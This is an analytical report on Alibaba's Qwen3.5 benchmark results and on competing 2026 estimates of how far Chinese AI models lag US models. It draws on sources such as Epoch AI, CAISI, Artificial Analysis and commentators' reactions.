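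Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 a score of 45 on its Intelligence Index in February, but it now lists the same weights at 34 because a later version of the index uses different tests. The February score therefore cannot be compared with that of a model the company tested in the autumn.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Qwen3.5-Plus, the hosted version, scored 147 and ranked 13th of the 158 models Epoch AI tracked at the time of release. Epoch AI appears to list the open version separately, dated 13 February, with a score of 148. GLM-5 scored 147, so the two Chinese models are level on this index, whereas Artificial Analysis put GLM-5 five points ahead.

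The two entries also give an idea of how much scores vary for what Alibaba describes as the same underlying model. The open version scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the hardest GPQA questions, and the hosted version scored 85%. Their scores were 89% and 87% on a set of practice problems for AIME, and 87% and 81% on DTBench, a test of conceptual reasoning. A lead of one or two points over a competitor means little when two versions of one model can differ by six. Alibaba's own GPQA figure of 88.4% is slightly higher than either of Epoch AI's, but close enough to be believable.

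#### Fresh programming problems

SWE-rebench (2026) ranks models on software problems from recent months, which they are unlikely to have seen in training. For February 2026 it used 57 problems from 46 code repositories. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B solved 59.9% of them on average, about three problems fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 65.3%. GPT-5.2 at a medium reasoning setting solved 64.4%, GLM-5 62.8% and Kimi K2.5 58.5%.

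Qwen3.5's weakness here was consistency. Given five attempts at each problem, it solved 71.9% at least once, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 with 70.2%. The inconsistency would matter little to a programmer who can run the model several times and check the results, but more to one who needs a correct answer the first time.

Qwen3.5 also cost more per problem in this test than Claude Opus 4.6 ($1.18 compared with $1.12), although Alibaba charges far less per token than Anthropic. This was partly because Qwen3.5 used 2.96 million tokens per problem, more than twice as many as the Claude model. The much smaller Qwen3.5-27B solved 58.9% at less than half the large model's cost, so the extra size brought almost no benefit on these problems.

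#### Work for investment bankers

Qwen3.5 was further behind on long office tasks. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 100 tasks of the kind that junior investment bankers receive, such as building a financial model in Excel or preparing slides for a client. Bankers took five hours on average per task. Experienced bankers wrote about 150 marking criteria for each task, and a separate AI agent checked each model's files against them. All models ran in the same software with high reasoning effort.

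Qwen3.5 earned 42.6% of the available marks, behind GLM-5 (46.8%), Claude Opus 4.5 (52.3%) and GPT-5.2 (56.1%). It beat two older closed American models, Grok 4 (31.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (29.4%). None of the nine models was good enough to replace a banker, since bankers in a separate review rated none of the AI-made files as ready to send.

Lau and colleagues also looked for the first clear mistake in each failed attempt. For Qwen3.5, 72% of these mistakes were in writing code or spreadsheet formulas, the highest share of any model. About 7% of its tool calls failed, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.2 and 4.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models recovered from most failed calls, but a five-hour assignment gives them many chances to go wrong.

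### The complaint about benchmark tuning

One day after the release, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, reported "numerous complaints of benchmaxing" about Qwen3.5 in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026). "Benchmaxing" means tuning a model to score well on public tests without making it equally better at other work. Lambert wrote that the same had happened with earlier Qwen models, but gave no examples or measurements. He added that faults in Alibaba's own service might explain some of the model's odd behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. This is plausible because when Artificial Analysis published its results, it found no other company offering the model, so most early users who did not run the weights themselves must have used Alibaba's service.

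The crudest way to tune a model to a benchmark is to train it on the test questions. A developer can also choose training tasks that raise the model's scores, without using the questions. Alibaba Cloud says it made its training tasks harder and more general "rather than optimizing for specific metrics", but it measured the success of that training by the model's average rank on five public benchmarks. Most developers do something similar. This practice makes the second kind of tuning possible even if Alibaba kept every test question out of its training data.

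In programming, Qwen3.5 did about as well against its competitors on problems written after its training as on older ones, which suggests that tuning does not explain much of its performance. It was 3.6 points behind GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which had been public for a year and a half, and 4.5 points behind on SWE-rebench's new problems. Against Kimi K2.5, it went from slightly behind to slightly ahead. Its score of 91.3 on the 2026 AIME is further evidence, since the contest took place only days before the model's release.

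The results on the bankers' tasks fit the complaint better. Qwen3.5 averaged 54.7 on Alibaba's six general tests of agents, one point below GPT-5.2. On BankerToolBench, which came out two months after the model, it scored 13.5 points below GPT-5.2. But the bankers' tasks are also longer and more specialised than most of Alibaba's tests, so the larger gap may only mean that the model is weaker at long tasks. GLM-5 scored more than nine points below GPT-5.2 on BankerToolBench, which suggests that part of the gap was common to Chinese open-weight models and had little to do with how Alibaba chose its training data.

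Two weeks after reporting the complaints, Lambert co-wrote a favourable review with Brand. After trying them, the two called the Qwen3.5 models "perfect workhorses for a wide range of tasks" and noted better style, better handling of instructions and better results in more languages. The review is compatible with the complaint because it compares Qwen3.5 with earlier Qwen models, while the complaint is that Qwen3.5's scores overstate how well it compares with other companies' models. Brand and Lambert did not publish scores from their trial, but the improvements they noticed in ordinary use are hard to explain by tuning alone, and they match the large gains that Artificial Analysis measured.

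The evidence suggests that Qwen3.5 is a real improvement over Qwen3, and that Alibaba's results exaggerated, at most moderately, how close it came to the American models as an agent. A better check would use unpublished tasks, as the US government's testing body CAISI did with DeepSeek's models.

### What "near the frontier" meant in February 2026

How close Qwen3.5 came to the other models depended heavily on the task. The next table averages the scores Alibaba reported in most of its benchmark categories, using only benchmarks with a result for all four models. Where Qwen3.5 has more than one score, on BrowseComp and BabyVision, the table uses the lower one.

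| Kind of task | Benchmarks | Qwen3.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents and text in images | 5 | 88.1 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 86.7 |
| Following instructions | 3 | 78.9 | 76.0 | 67.7 | 76.0 |
| Visual mathematics and puzzles | 9 | 68.2 | 63.9 | 55.7 | 68.2 |
| Searching the web | 5 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 59.5 | 57.1 |
| Understanding video | 7 | 81.6 | 82.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 |
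| Multilingual tasks | 8 | 81.0 | 79.5 | 81.0 | 83.6 |
| General knowledge | 4 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 88.3 |
| Long texts | 2 | 66.0 | 63.6 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| General work as an agent | 6 | 54.7 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 53.9 |
| Programming as an agent | 4 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 71.6 | 64.5 |
| Contest mathematics and programming | 5 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 91.0 |
| Hard science and expert questions | 3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 59.1 |

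Lambert warns that averages can hide a single very different result. GPT-5.2's multilingual average, for example, is low mainly because of one mathematics test, PolyMATH, where it scored 62.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.6. Even so, the results show that Qwen3.5 was at the level of the best American models in reading documents, following instructions and solving visual problems. It was clearly behind in hard science questions and contest problems, although only slightly behind Claude Opus 4.5.

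Qwen3.5's lead in following instructions is fairly well supported. The Hugging Face article *Qwen3.5: Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore* called the model exceptionally good at this based on Alibaba's scores, but said this needed confirmation from real use. Brand and Lambert provided some of that confirmation.

Alibaba's averages probably make Qwen3.5 look too strong as an agent. They put it between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, but BankerToolBench and *Vending-Bench 2* show a much wider gap. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, which Andon Labs created, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them dishonest. The hosted Qwen3.5-Plus finished with an average of $1 over five runs. GLM-5, an open-weight model, finished with $4,432, so having open weights doesn't explain Qwen's result.

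Vals AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus*, which also covers the hosted version, shows a similar divide. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, ranks that version ninth of 95 models on GPQA and 11th of 101 on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. It ranks 15th of 22 on Vibe Code Bench, where a model has to build a complete application, and near the middle of the company's overall index, at 16th of 36. These ranks are not directly comparable, because longer lists tend to include more old and weak models.

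Qwen3.5-Plus beat two American models on one test of specialised knowledge. *SPM-Bench* (2026) tests models on scanning probe microscopy, a way of imaging surfaces with an extremely fine tip. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 0.881 on the benchmark's main measure, compared with 0.863 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Alibaba's comparison omits Claude Opus 4.6, although the model was already available. SWE-rebench added it to its ranking on 13 February, three days before Alibaba released Qwen3.5. How much the omission matters depends on the task. Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor in microscopy, but on the bankers' assignments it scored 53.2%, less than one point above its predecessor.

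Qwen3.5 was near the frontier in February but had fallen behind by September. On 1 September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Qwen3.5's score of 76.4%, which had been less than five points below the best in Alibaba's February table, was more than 20 points below the top score.

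## Estimates of how far Chinese models trail

In 2026, estimates of the gap between Chinese and US models ranged from about five weeks to more than eight months. Most researchers express the gap as a capability lag, which is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a follower that scores as well. The result depends on the tests used, which models count, and the rule for deciding that two models are level. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen3.5 came close to US models that were two to three months old. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it was level with OpenAI's o3, which was ten months old.

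### Equal scores on different dates

Epoch AI calculates the lag for each date by taking the ECI score of the best Chinese model released by then and finding how long ago the leading US model last scored the same or lower. Scores within one point count as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It was never shorter than four months and peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. US models held the overall record throughout that period.

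A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then drops suddenly. The average lag is therefore longer than the lag on the day of a major Chinese release, when most news reports appear.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. In October 2025 it found that the best open models trailed by three months on average, or about seven ECI points. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it put the average gap at four months and eight points.

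Open models trail by four months and Chinese models by seven, even though the best open models of early 2026 were all Chinese. Part of the difference comes from earlier years, when Meta's Llama kept open models ahead of Chinese ones. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 scored 129, level with OpenAI's two-month-old GPT-4o, while the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, scored 125.

Another part comes from a more lenient rule for when an open model counts as level with a closed one. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. In the 2026 comparison, the open model counts as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

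The stricter figure fits the pace of progress better. Epoch AI finds that the record ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, an eight-point gap is about seven months of progress.

The table below uses Epoch AI's scores up to August 2026 to work out how far individual Chinese models lagged on the day of their release. Each lag is a range. The low end is the time since the release of the first record-setting US model that scored higher than the Chinese model, and the high end is the time since the release of the last one that the Chinese model equalled or beat. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), used the same method for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

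| Model | Released (2026) | ECI score | Points behind the best US model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | 6.9 | 5.7–7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 16 February | 147.2 | 9.0 | 8.2–10.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 7.6 | 5.0–6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | 12.5 | 8.5–10.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | 8.2 | 5.2–6.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | 10.5 | 6.9–8.3 |
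| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 August | 156.4 | 6.1 | 4.9–5.8 |

Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K3 were each the highest-scoring Chinese model when they came out. Their lag fell from between six and eight months in January to about five in July. This change is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which is consistent with a lag of three to eight months.

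The result also depends on whether all Chinese models are counted or only open ones. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3.7-Max private. GLM-5.2, the best open model when Z.ai released it a month later, scored lower than Qwen3.7-Max. Counting only open models in mid-June would therefore have put China about a month further behind.

### How CAISI measures ability

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model the agency had tested, and it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

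CAISI's calculation uses item response theory, a method from exam research for estimating how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If a model's ability, θ, equals a task's difficulty, δ, the model succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e raised to the power θ − δ, so a given difference in ability between two models multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

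CAISI reports ability on a scale like that of chess ratings, where each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the best US model in the comparison, scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4's, so GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 solves it half the time.

The same factor changes success rates by different amounts depending on how hard the task is. If V4 solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 58% of the time, but if V4 solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach about 99%. A benchmark of easy tasks can therefore hide a large difference in ability.

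The next table shows the percentages behind the estimate. It also includes GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested two months later.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Work out the rule behind abstract puzzles | 79 | 46 | not tested |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78 | 44 | 42 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard cybersecurity challenges | 71 | 32 | 39 |
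| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 81 | 74 | 75 |
| FrontierScience | Solve olympiad and research-level science problems | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve contest mathematics problems | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve contest mathematics problems | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve contest mathematics problems | 99 | 96 | 98 |

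The factor of 12.5 applies to a single task, and the benchmark averages differ by less. On PortBench, for example, the scores of 78% and 44% differ by a factor of about 4.5 in odds. The gap is smaller partly because a benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can do, which brings the averages closer together.

A single ability score also doesn't show how much V4's gap with GPT-5.5 varies by area. V4 was more than 30 points behind in abstract reasoning, PortBench and cybersecurity. It nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, where both models scored close to the maximum, so a customer who needs help with contest mathematics would hardly notice an eight-month lag.

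### Public tests, private tests and the objections to CAISI

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek's report does not include the three tests with the widest gaps in CAISI's table. Two of them, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, use tasks that are not public, so a developer cannot easily tune a model to them.

Epoch AI says its own estimates may be too favourable to open models for a similar reason. It notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones.

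But private tests cannot explain the whole difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates. GPT-5.5's largest lead, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive, which is public. V4 may be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks, and a developer has little reason to publish results in the areas where its model does worst. The six-month difference probably reflects both tuning to public tests and DeepSeek's selection of favourable ones, and CAISI's data cannot separate these effects.

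The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticized CAISI's report, saying that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own. It also objected that Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index showed the gap staying roughly constant, while CAISI's chart showed China falling further behind.

CAISI's report partly answers the suspicion of bias. The agency says it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance. It also ran V4 on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check that the model was working properly. Fixing the benchmarks in advance rules out picking those on which V4 happened to do badly, but CAISI could still have favored the kinds of task at which US models excel. CAISI created both PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and nobody outside the agency can examine PortBench's tasks.

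The estimated lag also depends on the weighting. Each field counts equally, so ARC-AGI-2 can affect the total as much as the three mathematics tests combined. Giving more weight to mathematics and science would have produced a shorter lag.

The ECI is a useful check on CAISI's estimate because Epoch AI is independent of the US government and uses different benchmarks. On the ECI, V4's lag at release was 8.5 to 10.4 months, at least as long as CAISI's estimate, so CAISI's tests do not seem to have been unusually unfavorable to V4. Treating V4 as China's best model was more misleading than the choice of tests, because Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, scored higher on the ECI and had a lag of only five to six months.

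CAISI's next estimate of the lag was shorter. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, six months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. That six-month gap is slightly less than the lag implied by the ECI.

The change from eight months to six may not be real progress, because CAISI changed its tests. The July assessment leaves out abstract reasoning, where V4 had been far behind. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. On PortBench, the only private test of capability in both reports, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and V4 scored 43.8%. This difference is well within the margin of error, so CAISI measured no progress on that test.

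Z.ai described GLM-5.2's programming ability as between Claude Opus 4.7's and Claude Opus 4.8's. On PortBench, the model scored far below even the older Opus 4.6, which had scored 60% in CAISI's May tests.

### Gaps given as percentages

According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, declared the gap "effectively closed". In March, the best US model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on a public leaderboard, and models from the two countries had traded the top place several times since early 2025.

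Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of Bloomberg, has published a series of estimates of the gap. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives the gap as 9% in May and 6% in June, compared with 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. China Daily reports that the gap fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

A percentage lead of this kind depends on where the scale starts. On a chess-style rating of about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is 40 points, which means the better model should win about 56% of direct comparisons. If every rating were 1,000 points lower, the same 40 points would be an 8% lead, but the expected win rate would not change. Percentages also differ widely between real scales. V4, for example, scores 6% lower than GPT-5.5 on the ECI and 37% lower on CAISI's scale.

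The AI Index figure is therefore compatible with a lag of several months. It shows that the best Chinese and US models were close on that leaderboard, but provides little evidence of how they would compare on long or difficult tasks. The Bloomberg Intelligence series is better evidence of the direction of change, provided the firm calculated each figure in the same way. It shows the gap narrowing steadily from May to September.

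### The dispute over Kimi K3

The widest disagreement of the year was over how far behind Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, was. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. By scaling01's count, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list and beat Fable 5 on 12.

K3 also ranked above both US models in front-end coding tests on Arena, a website where users vote on which model's work they prefer. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that K3 had "all but erased" the US lead. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models trail by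 six to eight months.

The writer scaling01 estimated K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months using the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months using the ECI. At the time, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consisted of agent tasks and short programming problems, which were K3's strengths. The ECI accounts for how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

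Moonshot's selection of benchmarks had a similar slant. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, none tested long texts, and hardly any tested serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

Other observers also doubted that K3 was as close as the leaderboards suggested. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, noticed some brittleness that suggested tuning to benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the weak FrontierMath result supports his reading. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute had just estimated that earlier open models lagged by four to seven months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment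 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly less capable than the newest leading models.

All these estimates measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago US models reached the level that Chinese models have now. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to reach the current US level, and it can be much longer. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available only to selected partners. Using Anthropic's figures, scaling01 estimated the model's ECI score at 161. It then extended the trend in Chinese scores and projected that they would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The same trend lines gave a backward-looking gap of only six months.

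Companies may keep a model to themselves for safety, legal or commercial reasons, which affects every estimate based on release dates because outsiders can't score a model they can't use. Anthropic's employees, for example, could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. CAISI had an unusual degree of access and included Mythos Preview in its July tests, where the model scored 80% on PortBench. The ECI record does not include it.

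Private models make the true lag longer than release dates suggest only if US developers hold theirs back for longer than Chinese developers do. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, applied this reasoning to Kimi K2.6, which had matched Claude Opus 4.6 on Artificial Analysis's index about two and a half months after Opus's release. The commenter supposed that Moonshot had released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, while Anthropic already had Mythos in February, and guessed that the true gap was about six months.

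In July scaling01 predicted that talk of Chinese models catching up would end once OpenAI and Anthropic released their next generation of models, which they had presumably finished training. The prediction largely came true in the autumn.

### From Qwen3.8-Max to December 2026

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in early August, about two and a half weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, six times as many as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in Alibaba's tests the model performed comparably to Claude Fable 5, doing better in programming and worse on some tests of general reasoning. On Arena, it ranked first among Chinese models for text and second in the world for images. Its ECI score was 156.4, slightly below K3's.

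Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but not those of its successor, Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November. According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), the new model has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same number as Qwen3.8-Max. The best Chinese model may therefore be closed again, as it was in May and June, and a study that counts only open models would leave out Alibaba's strongest.

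The first reports on Qwen4-Max were mixed. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) says the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, but Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 a week earlier. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), counts 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's announcement. Qwen4-Max led on four, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 led on the other 12.

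Qwen4-Max was nonetheless a large improvement for Alibaba. It scored nine points higher than Qwen3.8-Max on the Artificial Analysis index and cost about 67% less to run through the tests, according to *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* (一水, 2026).

US models improved faster than Chinese ones. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 12th with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January, the gap between the leading US and Chinese models had been four points.

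Part of this increase comes from a new version of the index. Private questions now make up 60% of it and complex agent tasks 55%, and Chinese models had already done poorly on both in CAISI's evaluations. But new US models account for much of the recent change. In just over a month, the best US score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18.

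Chinese models also lost some of their cost advantage. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Not every Chinese model is so expensive, but users could no longer assume that a less capable Chinese model would be cheaper.

The highest US score on the ECI has also risen quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. Epoch AI had changed its statistical method by then, but this shifted recent models' scores by only about one point on average. Fable 5.2 is therefore about 17 points above Kimi K3, while Fable 5 was five points above it in July.

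If no later Chinese model had improved on K3, the lag would have grown to about eight months by the time Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The real lag is probably shorter, because Kimi K3.1, Qwen4-Max and MiniMax-M4 have since come out. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months. One of the new Chinese models would have to score 166 to bring the gap back to the eight points of early 2026, and no US model had scored that high by the end of July.

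The available measures moved in different directions during the year:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, best Chinese model at release | 5.7–7.6 months (January) | 4.4–5.3 months (July) | Narrower |
| ECI, open models against closed | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May) | Slightly wider |
| CAISI, overall capability | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 6 months (GLM-5.2) | Narrower, but with different tests |
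| Bloomberg Intelligence | 9% (May) | About 3% (September) | Narrower |
| Artificial Analysis index | 4 points (January) | 18 points (December) | Wider, partly because of different tests |

The figures showing a narrower gap all date from September or earlier, and the only December figure shows a much wider one. Chinese developers most likely gained ground until the summer, then lost at least some of it when the next generation of US models came out in the autumn.

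The same lag in months also represents a larger gap in capability than it did at the start of the year. The record ECI score rose by 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, about twice the usual pace. A five-month lag therefore grew from about six points at the older pace to more than 11 at the autumn pace. Mowshowitz had made this point about Kimi K3 in July, writing that "the months are denser now" although the lag was fewer months than before.

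## What commentators and markets concluded

When Alibaba released Qwen3.5, commentators had little evidence beyond the company's own scores and a new ranking from Artificial Analysis. Most agreed that the model was good, but they disagreed about whether China was catching up and how much rankings still mattered to people choosing a model. A week later, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on its models' outputs, which started a second argument, about why Chinese models stay so close to US models in performance.

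### Catching up, or always a few months behind

A remark from January resurfaced that week. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told a CNBC podcast that Chinese models might be "only a matter of months behind", according to Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that Hassabis pointed to models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. He also said that China had not produced scientific breakthroughs, which he attributed more to mindset than to talent or hardware.

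Hassabis's remark changed as it spread. In the week of the release, The Daily Upside's *Can Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Help Chinese AI Catch Up?* reported that he thought Chinese AI was months away from catching up. That forecast could come true only if Chinese developers improved faster than American ones. The words Neowin quotes describe the current gap, which could stay at a few months indefinitely.

Recode China AI estimated that Chinese developers were within three months of the best US models. The US models they had chosen to compete with were about three months old, so the estimate depends on the Chinese models really matching them. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Qwen3.5 was eight to ten months behind. The newsletter had better evidence that Chinese developers' ambitions had changed. It wrote that three years earlier they had published models mainly to win goodwill among programmers, and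 that they were now promoting them in fluent English against GPT, Claude and Gemini. Moonshot reported that its revenue from overseas developers had quadrupled since November.

Nathan Lambert, who calls himself one of open models' biggest advocates, thought the excitement was overblown. The day after the release, he wrote that every four to six months a new open model prompts claims that the gap has never been smaller, yet it stays at about six months. He expected a gap of six to nine months to remain normal, mainly because developers can tune models to public benchmarks more easily than to the work customers pay for, which the leading US companies understand better. He made an exception for programming, where public code and automatic checks of the results give everyone plenty to train on.

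Lambert expected open models to have great influence by slower routes. When Llama was the leading open model, researchers in the US and China experimented on it, and their findings shaped later models. Qwen now has that role. Lambert also expected governments that want their own AI to start from open weights, and businesses outside the richest countries to use open models where ChatGPT does not suit their needs.

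Some specialists expected the gap to widen and narrow in turn. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a leading company finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) quotes Tang Jie of the Chinese company Zhipu AI as saying that the gap with the United States might be widening.

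The optimists looked right until the summer. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Lambert cut his estimate of the gap to three to five months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* and wrote that people should now think it more likely that China could take the lead outright. The next US models widened the gap again. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual-reasoning test in September and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. Lambert's February forecast therefore held up better than either "within three months" or his July revision. The cycles that SemiAnalysis describes fit the year best, since they allow for both the narrower gap in the summer and the wider one in the autumn.

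### Price, control and agents

Several commentators cared less about Qwen3.5's rank. VentureBeat emphasized that companies could now "run, own, and control" a model that competed with those they had to rent. It advised corporate technology managers to treat Qwen3.5 as a serious purchase option, partly because lawyers already know the Apache 2.0 licence. The Decoder reported mixed scores and a price far below those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it considered normal for a Chinese developer by then.

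The claim that Qwen3.5 cost one eighteenth as much as Gemini 3 Pro did not apply to American buyers, because it was based on Alibaba's price in mainland China, as Recode China AI confirms. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many companies' models, Qwen3.5 cost $0.40 per million input tokens, still only a fifth of Google's price.

Marc Einstein, research director at Counterpoint Research, told CNBC that AI companies were preparing for agents that could "upend traditional Internet business models", according to B2B News (2026). If an agent can compare shops and place the order, a customer may never visit a shopping site. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Alibaba’s Latest Open-Weight Qwen3.5 Enters a Crowded Field* therefore described Alibaba's rapid releases as both defensive and offensive.

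Alibaba was already selling through its own AI agent. In The Daily Upside's example, a user asks the Qwen app to plan a Lunar New Year trip, then books it through Alibaba's travel agency. The publication also reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were spending a combined total of nearly $650 million on holiday incentives, and that so many people used the Qwen app that Alibaba had to pause its promotions to restore service.

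Usage later in the year supported the emphasis on price. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. The four companies' traffic almost tripled in that time, but total traffic grew faster. These figures probably exaggerate the change in the market as a whole, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and most Claude users do not go through it, as Epoch AI points out.

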